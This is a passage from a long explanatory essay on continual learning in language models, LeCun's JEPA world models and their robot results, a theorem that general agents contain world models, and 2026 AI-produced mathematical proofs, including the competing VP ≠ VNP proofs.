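If Friday's request is in the same conversation, the correction is still in the context and the assistant will probably follow it. A new conversation doesn't include the correction, so the assistant is likely to repeat its mistake. Even in the old conversation, four days of other work may have pushed the correction out of the context or buried it among thousands of lines.

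With external memory, the scaffold saves a note on Monday, such as "Leave refunded orders out of revenue". On Friday, it searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the context. This works across conversations, and the manager can read, correct or delete the note. But the search might miss the note, because Friday's request mentions neither refunds nor revenue.

With a weight update, the developers train the model on the correction, so on Friday it leaves refunds out without needing a note. The model might also apply the lesson to related tasks that no search would have connected with it. But it might apply the lesson too widely, for example by leaving refunds out of a report on refunds, or get worse at something unrelated. The lesson would also be hard to remove if the shop changed its policy.

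A short note is enough to convey a rule about refunds, but it is a poor substitute for practice. Patel imagines teaching children the saxophone by giving each pupil only one attempt, then having the next pupil read the teacher's notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no pupil will play well at the first attempt. This example slightly understates the ability of language models, which do carry out many written instructions at the first attempt. The comparison is more convincing for skills such as editing, where even an expert can't write down everything that makes one version better than another.

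### Measured learning and forgetting

To learn a lesson through a weight update, a model needs more than the lesson itself. Yang's solution is to have a language model rewrite a small collection of documents in many ways. In the paper behind that part of the thesis, Yang and colleagues started with about 1.3 million tokens of books and articles and generated 455 million tokens of new text about the people and ideas in them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this text.

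The model's score on questions about the documents, without access to them, rose from about 39% to 56%. Training on the original text alone slightly lowered the score. Without the extra training, the model scored about 60% when it could look up passages, and combining the two methods gave about 63%. External memory and weight updates therefore complement each other, at least for facts.

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". His objection makes sense if synthetic data has to replace contact with the world, because a model can't discover new facts by rewriting old ones. In Yang's experiment, the rewriting was only meant to help the model absorb facts already in the documents. TMTPost similarly distinguishes unchecked generated data, which can make errors accumulate, from data that has passed a reliable test.

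The harder problem is to add knowledge without damaging the rest of the model. In October 2025, Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the company's internal documents and measured the gain and the loss:

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
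| The same mixture, then correction by the original model | 41% | 83% |

In the last step, the new model wrote answers to ordinary chat prompts, and training moved each of its predictions towards the original model's. This recovered most of the lost skill and kept nearly all the new knowledge.

Another method limits which parameters can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta used a model with a large set of memory slots and updated only those that new facts activated unusually strongly. Ordinary training on these facts cut the model's score on a separate general-knowledge test by 89%. Training a small add-on cut it by 71%, and updating only the selected slots cut it by 11%. The model learned about as much in each case.

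Forgetting can also build up over many updates. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The model learned individual passages well but gradually lost earlier ones as it made more updates. In January 2026, however, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT published a method that let a model learn a short series of skills without getting worse at the earlier ones. They gave the model a worked example in its context, then trained the same model to respond without the example as it had with it.

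These results show that catastrophic forgetting isn't inevitable in language models. But an 11% drop would still be serious if it happened every week, and an assistant might need thousands of updates over several years. The experiments are also small, and most test facts or narrow skills rather than a job.

### Learning in released products

Some companies already update their models' parameters using data from deployment. In September 2025, the makers of the coding tool Cursor described how they trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They released new versions throughout the day, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and used RL to train the next version on the results. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

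Tab is a small, specialised model that learned from all its users together, unlike an assistant that learns one manager's rule about refunds. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic added to ChatGPT and Claude in 2024 and 2025 handle individual lessons, but they do so by storing text and returning it to the context.

Those descriptions don't rule out that some leading assistants may now update their parameters for individual users. People can't tell by using a product, because an assistant that remembers a correction could have stored it in its parameters or outside them. The company would have to disclose how its system works.

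### Patel's dilemma

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Patel, who thinks the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. Patel argues that this weakness, not managers' caution, prevents large companies from getting normal human work out of language models.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies this to how laboratories spend their money. They pay other companies to build RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He therefore finds it odd to expect AGI soon and also be enthusiastic about this kind of training.

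The dilemma overlooks the possibility that the training helps to produce a model that can learn. A medical student spends years on general courses and then learns the habits of a particular hospital in a few weeks. Practising many kinds of work may similarly make a model better at picking up the next kind from instructions and notes. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to teach common skills in advance, because they can teach a model Excel once and copy the result to every customer, even if each copy could eventually have learned it alone.

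Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Patel's earlier writing by calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected reasoning models with long contexts and well-organised records to adapt so quickly that the result would feel like learning, perhaps by 2027. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argued that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model doesn't. Mowshowitz added that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem stays solved.

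Silver and Sutton's definition of learning from experience is compatible with this reply, because it includes adaptation within the context as well as changes to the parameters. The dispute with Lambert is therefore mostly about whether notes can hold enough. They can probably hold an employer's rules, preferences and past decisions, but nobody has shown that they can hold everything an employee learns in several years, including things that neither the employee nor the employer could put into words.

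### Addition or replacement

Sutton argues, in Patel's summary on Podfriend, that language models can't learn on the job however large they become, so continual learning will need a new architecture. An agent with that architecture would learn as it went along, as animals do, without a special training phase, and would make language models obsolete.

The existing methods favour adding continual learning to generative models over replacing them. All the successful updates in the experiments above started with a pretrained language model, and most of them depended on its abilities. Yang's method needs a model that can rewrite a document accurately, and Shenfeld's needs one that can already learn from an example in its context. A network with random parameters can do neither. If notes and occasional updates are enough for continual learning, that will support the view that generative models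 are a sufficient foundation. If continual learning requires a new architecture that still starts from pretraining, the view that generative models are only part of the foundation will be closer to the truth.

Pretraining could also remain useful if the new architecture is built. An agent that can learn anything on the job would still save time by starting with what people have already written, and its owner could copy that knowledge for free. Sutton would need to show that pretraining does lasting harm, for example by keeping the agent from exploring ideas that people have never had. AlphaGo Zero's victory over Master suggests that this can happen in Go. A comparable result on open-ended work, from an agent that had never seen human data, would be strong evidence for replacing pretraining. Ineffable is trying to produce such a result.

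## World models as an alternative to generating text and images

Like Sutton, Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong foundation, but he would still use pretraining. He wants AI systems to learn mainly from video, and to predict the outline of what will happen instead of generating every word or pixel. The result would be a world model, which predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. A robot with a good world model could work out what a movement would do before making it.

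Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers video generators and learned simulators. 虎嗅网's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), a Chinese feature, quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that the term now stands for everything current AI lacks.

### Why LeCun calls language models a dead end

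LeCun decided to leave Meta in November 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence.

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He also says he can't imagine a true agent that is unable to foresee the consequences of its actions. A language model produces one token after another, and nothing in that procedure requires it to compare possible futures. LeCun would prefer the kind of agent he outlined in 2017, which predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the best.

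LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model generates text, because each extra token is another chance for the answer to go wrong. The argument about agents' long tasks uses the same arithmetic, and both have the same weakness, because a model can correct its mistakes. Errors can also accumulate in LeCun's alternative, since a world model that looks many steps ahead has to feed each prediction into the next. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation of their own system, which LeCun helped to develop.

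The objection about foresight is stronger, but it applies more to early chatbots than to today's agents, which can weigh several approaches and test their work. They do this in text, so the objection now depends on whether a model trained mostly on text can predict physical consequences well enough.

### How much data a child takes in

LeCun's best-known argument for video is a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, takes from a recent interview. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

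20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds the child's data and the model's data to about 100 terabytes each. The child has received 1.3 to 1.9 times as many bytes as the model, based on his figures before rounding.

The arithmetic is correct, but raw bytes don't measure useful information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes about one wall. An uncompressed recording of television static takes up as much space as a film of the same length, but a viewer learns nothing from it. The sentence "the red berries are poisonous" takes up about 30 bytes, and someone who reads it can learn of the danger without eating the berries.

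Comparing compressed sizes is fairer, and it shrinks both totals. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, the text would fit into roughly 7 to 10 terabytes. Video usually shrinks much further. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) reduced each video frame to 192 numbers and could still redraw the scene from them. Those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, compared with about 150 kilobytes for an uncompressed picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The scenes were simple, such as a block on a plain surface, so video of ordinary life would not compress as well.

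LeCun's own design also weakens the calculation. Assran and colleagues avoid predicting pixels because so much visual detail is unpredictable, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. If a learner should discard most of that detail, most of the 115 terabytes shouldn't count. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence, though they can still learn from touch and hearing.

The calculation does show that text is not the only large source of data, which is a reason to train on video. But developers can train generative models on video too.

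### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. For a robot with a camera, a simple version of the training works like this:

1. An encoder turns the current image into an embedding, zₜ.
2. The same encoder turns the next image into another embedding, zₜ₊₁.
3. A predictor takes zₜ and the robot's action, aₜ, and outputs a guess, ẑₜ₊₁.
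4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the guess and the real embedding.

The loss is therefore:

L_JEPA = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

A generative model of the same video has to give a high probability to the next image itself, o:

L_generative = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a ball covering four pixels rolls past a tree whose leaves cover 1,000 pixels, each of which flickers at random between black (0) and white (1). The best guess for a model that predicts pixels is grey for every leaf pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 250 in total. Putting the ball in the wrong place adds at most 8, so learning where the ball goes reduces the total error only slightly. A JEPA's encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that predicting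 pixels uses up a model's capacity on texture and lighting that may not matter for action.

But the encoder can also leave out the ball. If it gives every image the same embedding, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, even though the embedding contains no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs aims to prevent it.

Assran and colleagues take the target embeddings from a second encoder, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Training doesn't adjust the second encoder directly, so it can't simply move the targets to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited. Other teams avoid collapse by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it fixed.

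LeWorldModel adds a second term to the loss instead:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings, Z, onto 1,024 random directions and penalises them if their distribution along those directions doesn't resemble a bell curve. Identical embeddings form a spike in every direction, so the penalty is large. The penalty's weight, λ, is normally 0.1 and is the only setting that needs careful tuning. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

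Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that the embeddings are useful. An encoder might record the colour of the walls, which varies between rooms and is easy to predict, but omit the angle of the robot's hand. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, therefore also trained their model to infer which action had caused each change and to match the robot's physical position and motion. The model succeeded in 98% of attempts at pushing a block into place and 87% at moving a cube.

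### Choosing actions by search

A trained JEPA doesn't act by itself. To use one for planning, someone gives the robot a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, and the encoder turns it into an embedding, z_g. The planning program makes up hundreds of random action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead after H steps. It scores each sequence by its distance from the goal:

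cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖

The program keeps the best sequences, creates new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

This procedure needs no reward, unlike learning by trial and error, and one model can be used for any goal that someone can photograph. Speed also matters, because many sequences have to be considered before each action. Assran and colleagues considered 800 sequences in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, 80 sequences per round took four minutes per action. Cosmos was about 150 times slower per sequence because it had to generate video for each one.

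### Results on robots

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The team then froze its encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They compared the result with Cosmos and with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations and had trained on more than a million robot recordings. These are the success rates in one laboratory, with ten attempts per task:

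| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

This is an impressive result for 62 hours of recordings, because the robot worked in a room that did not appear in its training data. But the team gave V-JEPA 2 two intermediate pictures for the pick-and-place tasks and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Cosmos might also have done better with as many candidate sequences as V-JEPA 2, though planning each action would then have taken about 40 minutes.

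Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether the approach improves with scale. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error L followed a curve in training compute C:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the larger models' errors, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001. JEPAs therefore have a scaling law too, so predictable improvement is not unique to generative models.

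In simulation, models could steer the arm after about 10²⁰ computing operations, get round an obstacle after about 10²¹ and push an object towards a target only after about 10²². The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, about a thousandth of the 10²⁶ that McCandlish gave as a ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models. Nobody has tested a JEPA of this kind at the scale of a leading language model. Scale alone may not help much, though, because the team found that its models were close to the limit of what they could learn from their robot data.

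A world model's design still makes a large difference. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) divides a scene into objects instead of small square patches. It succeeded in 86.1% of attempts on four kinds of arm task, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, which never placed an object. Changes in conditions also remain a problem. The planner in *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 96.5% of the time on four standard tasks but 73.8% when the dynamics changed.

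### Robots built on generative models

Many robotics teams start with a generative model of text and pictures and train it to output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented each movement as a short string of tokens, so the model could predict actions the way it predicts words. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had taught it what "extinct" meant.

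The RT-2 paper also measured how much pretraining contributed. A version with 5 billion parameters trained only on robot data succeeded in about 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with about 42% when training started from the pretrained model. By this measure, much of the robot's ability to generalise came from a generative model.

Zholus and colleagues ran two newer models of this type, π0.5 and π0-FAST, on the same real robot as their JEPA:

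| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

The researchers warn against comparing these results directly, because the goals and the training differed. They suspect that the π models failed at lifting partly because "lift" is a rare instruction in the robot data. Giving the goal as a picture avoids that problem, but many everyday instructions, such as "put away anything that could go off", are awkward to give this way. RoboJEPA received only the final picture, so its score on the hardest task also suggests how much the intermediate pictures helped V-JEPA 2.

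Small robot models can outperform larger ones built on a pretrained language model. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes compact robot models and compares them with JEPA-WAM, which builds on Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5. After training on the same 20 tasks, a compact model succeeded 95.2% of the time in normal conditions and 56.5% when conditions varied at random, compared with 79.9% and 36.9% for JEPA-WAM. These tasks test practised movements more than general knowledge, so a language model has little opportunity to help.

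The two approaches also work well together. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a record for models of about 8 billion parameters. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) proposes adding V-JEPA 2's embeddings to robot models built on language models, after finding that the embeddings captured the positions of the arm and the objects more precisely than two popular image encoders did. These results are stronger evidence that generative models are a partial foundation than that they are the wrong one.

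### When a video generator is a world model

A video generator becomes a world model once its predictions depend on actions. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from 2024, learned from internet videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. It inferred eight actions that could explain how one frame led to the next, and people could use those actions to play in worlds it generated. Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames a second. Waymo adapted it in February 2026 to simulate dangers that its driverless cars rarely meet, such as tornadoes.

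An agent can also practise inside a generated world. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then let it learn by trial and error within its own predictions, without playing the game itself. It then found diamonds in the real game, which can take more than 20,000 actions, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Because Dreamer 4 practises in advance, it avoids the slow search that made Cosmos impractical. The Cosmos results are therefore evidence against planning by generating video, but not against generative world models in general.

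LeCun's central technical claim is that predicting embeddings teaches a model more about action than predicting pixels does. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* by trying to recover a robot's action from a model's embeddings before and after the movement. They scored this with R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting embeddings, scored 0.455, and VideoMAE, which learned by filling in missing pixels of video, scored 0.513. After further training to identify actions, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.863 and VideoMAE 0.829. An encoder trained only on still images reached 0.156.

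Part of the result supports LeCun's view. Two image compressors reproduced pictures very accurately but scored below zero, so accurate reproduction doesn't show that a model has learned what matters for action. But V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE scored almost the same, which suggests that learning from video matters more than whether the model predicts pixels or embeddings. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the encoders had different training data and designs. Yeom and colleagues also found that encoders with better scores on this test did not reliably make robots more successful.

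Predicting embeddings may still be better in some conditions. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to validate a mathematical theory of JEPAs and found that predicting embeddings was more robust when the images contained unpredictable detail, as the example of the leaves suggests. The drawback, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), is that people and ordinary software can't read the predictions, whereas anyone can watch a generated video.

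The boundary between the two kinds of model is unclear. *Var-JEPA* (2026) shows that a JEPA-like design follows naturally from a type of generative model with hidden variables, and the model it presents also reconstructs the input. Much of the dispute is therefore about which parts of the future a model should be trained to predict, a narrower disagreement than "generative models are a dead end" suggests.

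Neither target has yet produced a reliable grasp of physics. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not reliably when one changed colour, which suggests that the model had learned something about how objects move. But on IntPhys 2, Meta's 2025 test of whether models can judge if more complex scenes are physically possible, V-JEPA 2 and leading language models that accept video mostly scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

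### Looking for world models inside language models

A language model might already have learned a world model from text. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Another network could still determine the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the team altered the activations to change a piece on this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the board to make its predictions.

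In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid routes nearly every time, but the streets implied by their answers included impossible roads. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of the turns, one model's success rate fell to roughly two thirds. 虎嗅网 presents the study as evidence that language models lack the mental map a person would use.

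But models trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones. Data from drivers who take only the shortest route rarely includes what happens after a wrong turn, so the poor performance may have been due more to the data than to the method. A JEPA trained only on successful movements could also fail to learn what happens after a mistake.

A language model can also learn to predict the results of actions directly. An agent trained to predict what a command will print is learning a generative world model of a computer. In 2025, Meta released one such system, Code World Model, which trained on records of how programs change their data as they run.

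### The theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. A goal can have up to n steps, which the agent must complete in order. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

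The proof extracts the agent's world model from its choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 30% of the time, and the agent will press it 20 times. The agent can aim for the light to come on at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it chose. As k increases, a competent agent switches goals at around six, which is 30% of 20. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the agent's knowledge of the whole environment.

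If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the recovered one, the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the light, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 for goals of 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,000. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, even if it does so perfectly.

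They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't observe the full state of their environment.

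On this evidence, LeCun is right that a general agent needs a world model. But the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent learned, so a language model trained with RL also has a world model if it can reach many long-term goals. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so success at programming would imply a model of software but not of falling glasses. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or that a separate world model would be a quicker way to build a general agent.

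### What LeCun's company has shown

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle still showed that current models were brittle.

Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta and now leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), though AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. AMI's secrecy makes its progress hard to judge. The strongest public evidence that JEPAs work on real robots comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer.

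## Combining generative models with search, programs and proof checkers

LeCun would replace generative models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, would keep neural networks but add what they think the networks lack. Marcus would add explicit symbols and rules, and Chollet would add a search for programs. If either is right, generative models are at most a partial foundation. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is a good test of both views, because exact software checked much of it.

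### Marcus and rules over variables

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. Given 1111, a person who had seen the same examples would answer 1111, but the network output 1110. Because the last input was always 0 during training, the parameters attached to it never changed, and the network learned to make the last output 0 every time. The one-line program output = x copies 1111 correctly because x is a variable that can stand for any number.

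Marcus concludes that a system without built-in operations on variables won't reliably extend a rule to inputs unlike its training data. Language models have partly refuted this. They can copy strings they have never seen, because they use the same parameters at every position in a text and they learned a general copying operation during training.

The dispute is now mainly about reliability. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed at around ten discs (1,023 moves), even when the prompt included the algorithm. Marcus thought this confirmed his view. Critics answered that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that the same models could write a short program to print every move.

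### Chollet and the search for short programs

Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks this requires program synthesis, which means finding a short program p that turns every example input x into the right output y:

p* = the shortest p such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i

Suppose a program must turn (4, 7) into (7, 4) and (1, 5, 2) into (2, 5, 1). "Sort from largest to smallest" fits the first example but not the second, while "reverse the list" fits both. The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ ten-step programs, so Chollet wants a neural network to suggest which ones to try.

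Chollet claims that a model relying on stored patterns will fail at unfamiliar tasks however large it becomes, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. When OpenAI's o3 did well on them in December 2024, he suggested that its chains of thought were programs written in ordinary language and that it was searching through them. That may be a fair description, but if a chain of thought counts as a program, then RL has already taught generative models to do program synthesis, and his claim no longer implies that they need a separate component.

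Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is closer to the original proposal, with a language model serving as the guide that Chollet had asked for. The model rewrites a program, other software runs and scores the new version, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next attempt. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

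### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite, combines a generator with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next token of code and mathematical text, then to imitate proofs that people had written in Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, AlphaProof would start from m = 2a and n = 2b and try to find a number c such that m + n = 2c. The network proposes several next steps and estimates how much work would remain after each.

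One proposal might be to set c to a + b. Lean carries out the step and returns a new goal, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which a standard algebra command proves. Another proposal might be to set c to a − b. Lean accepts this step too because it is valid, but the new goal is false for most numbers, so it can't be proved. Since Lean doesn't reject valid steps that are useless, the network has to estimate which steps are promising, and a search program modelled on AlphaGo's mostly explores those.

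When no goals remain, the proof is complete. AlphaProof then trains on the successful steps, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements for practice. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five of about 600 contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) notes that many earlier attempts to solve such problems with language models had failed, and says the key difference was the use of symbolic representations and proof checking.

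That explanation stopped holding for olympiad problems a year later, in July 2025, when general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean.

### Research proofs in ordinary prose

In February 2026, OpenAI used a model to attempt ten research problems whose solutions specialists had found but not yet published. After feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. It noted that it was hard to establish whether a proof was correct without such experts.

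In May, a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that it was a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a scaffold to search through proof strategies. Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total. People and the model then turned the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean version of each proof only after that.

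On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Prompting a single agent once is a much simpler procedure than AlphaProof's search.

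Three larger results followed on October 26. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how waves focus. It implies that very strong focusing must be brief, so focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional version in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation.

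The model also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The third result was in quantum physics and included a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, another Chinese report, gives the dates:

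| Result | Proof in prose | Version in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | September 9 | October 16 |
| Exponential time hypothesis is false | October 16 | October 17 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | October 18 | October 19 |

In each case the model had a complete proof before Lean checked it. The dates leave open whether the model ran code or tested smaller steps along the way, but Lean can't have guided the search the way it guides AlphaProof's.

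### The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture is about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products, but the formulas still differ only in their signs. Even so, there is a shortcut for computing the determinant but apparently none for the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) estimates that a 30-by-30 determinant takes roughly 810,000 operations, while a standard method for the permanent takes about 970 billion.

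VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a small number of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. To prove that they differ, one has to show that no method for the permanent, including those nobody has thought of, needs only a fixed power of m operations for an m-by-m table. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese article, puts the best lower bound of the previous four decades at about m² log m. The paper that Anthropic published on November 23 proves that the permanent needs more than

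m^(c · ∛(log m))

operations for some constant c and all large m. The exponent grows very slowly, and doubling it means replacing m by m⁸. But it has no upper limit, so the bound eventually exceeds m², m¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Lean verified the steps of the proof, and a second program checked them again. Neither program could check whether the formal theorem meant the same as the one in the paper, so Anthropic had AI readers do that. Faisal lists the discovery before the formal proof but doesn't date either, so their order is less certain than it is for the October results.

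OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Finding such a proof therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory's model.

### What the checker contributed

A checker is most useful when proofs build on each other. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's October 6 release. One paper in the release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new papers in the release, so a mistake in any of the three could undermine the result. Doubts therefore build up along a chain of prose proofs, as errors do in an agent's long tasks. Formal proofs don't accumulate doubt this way, so a model can safely build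 on its earlier work.

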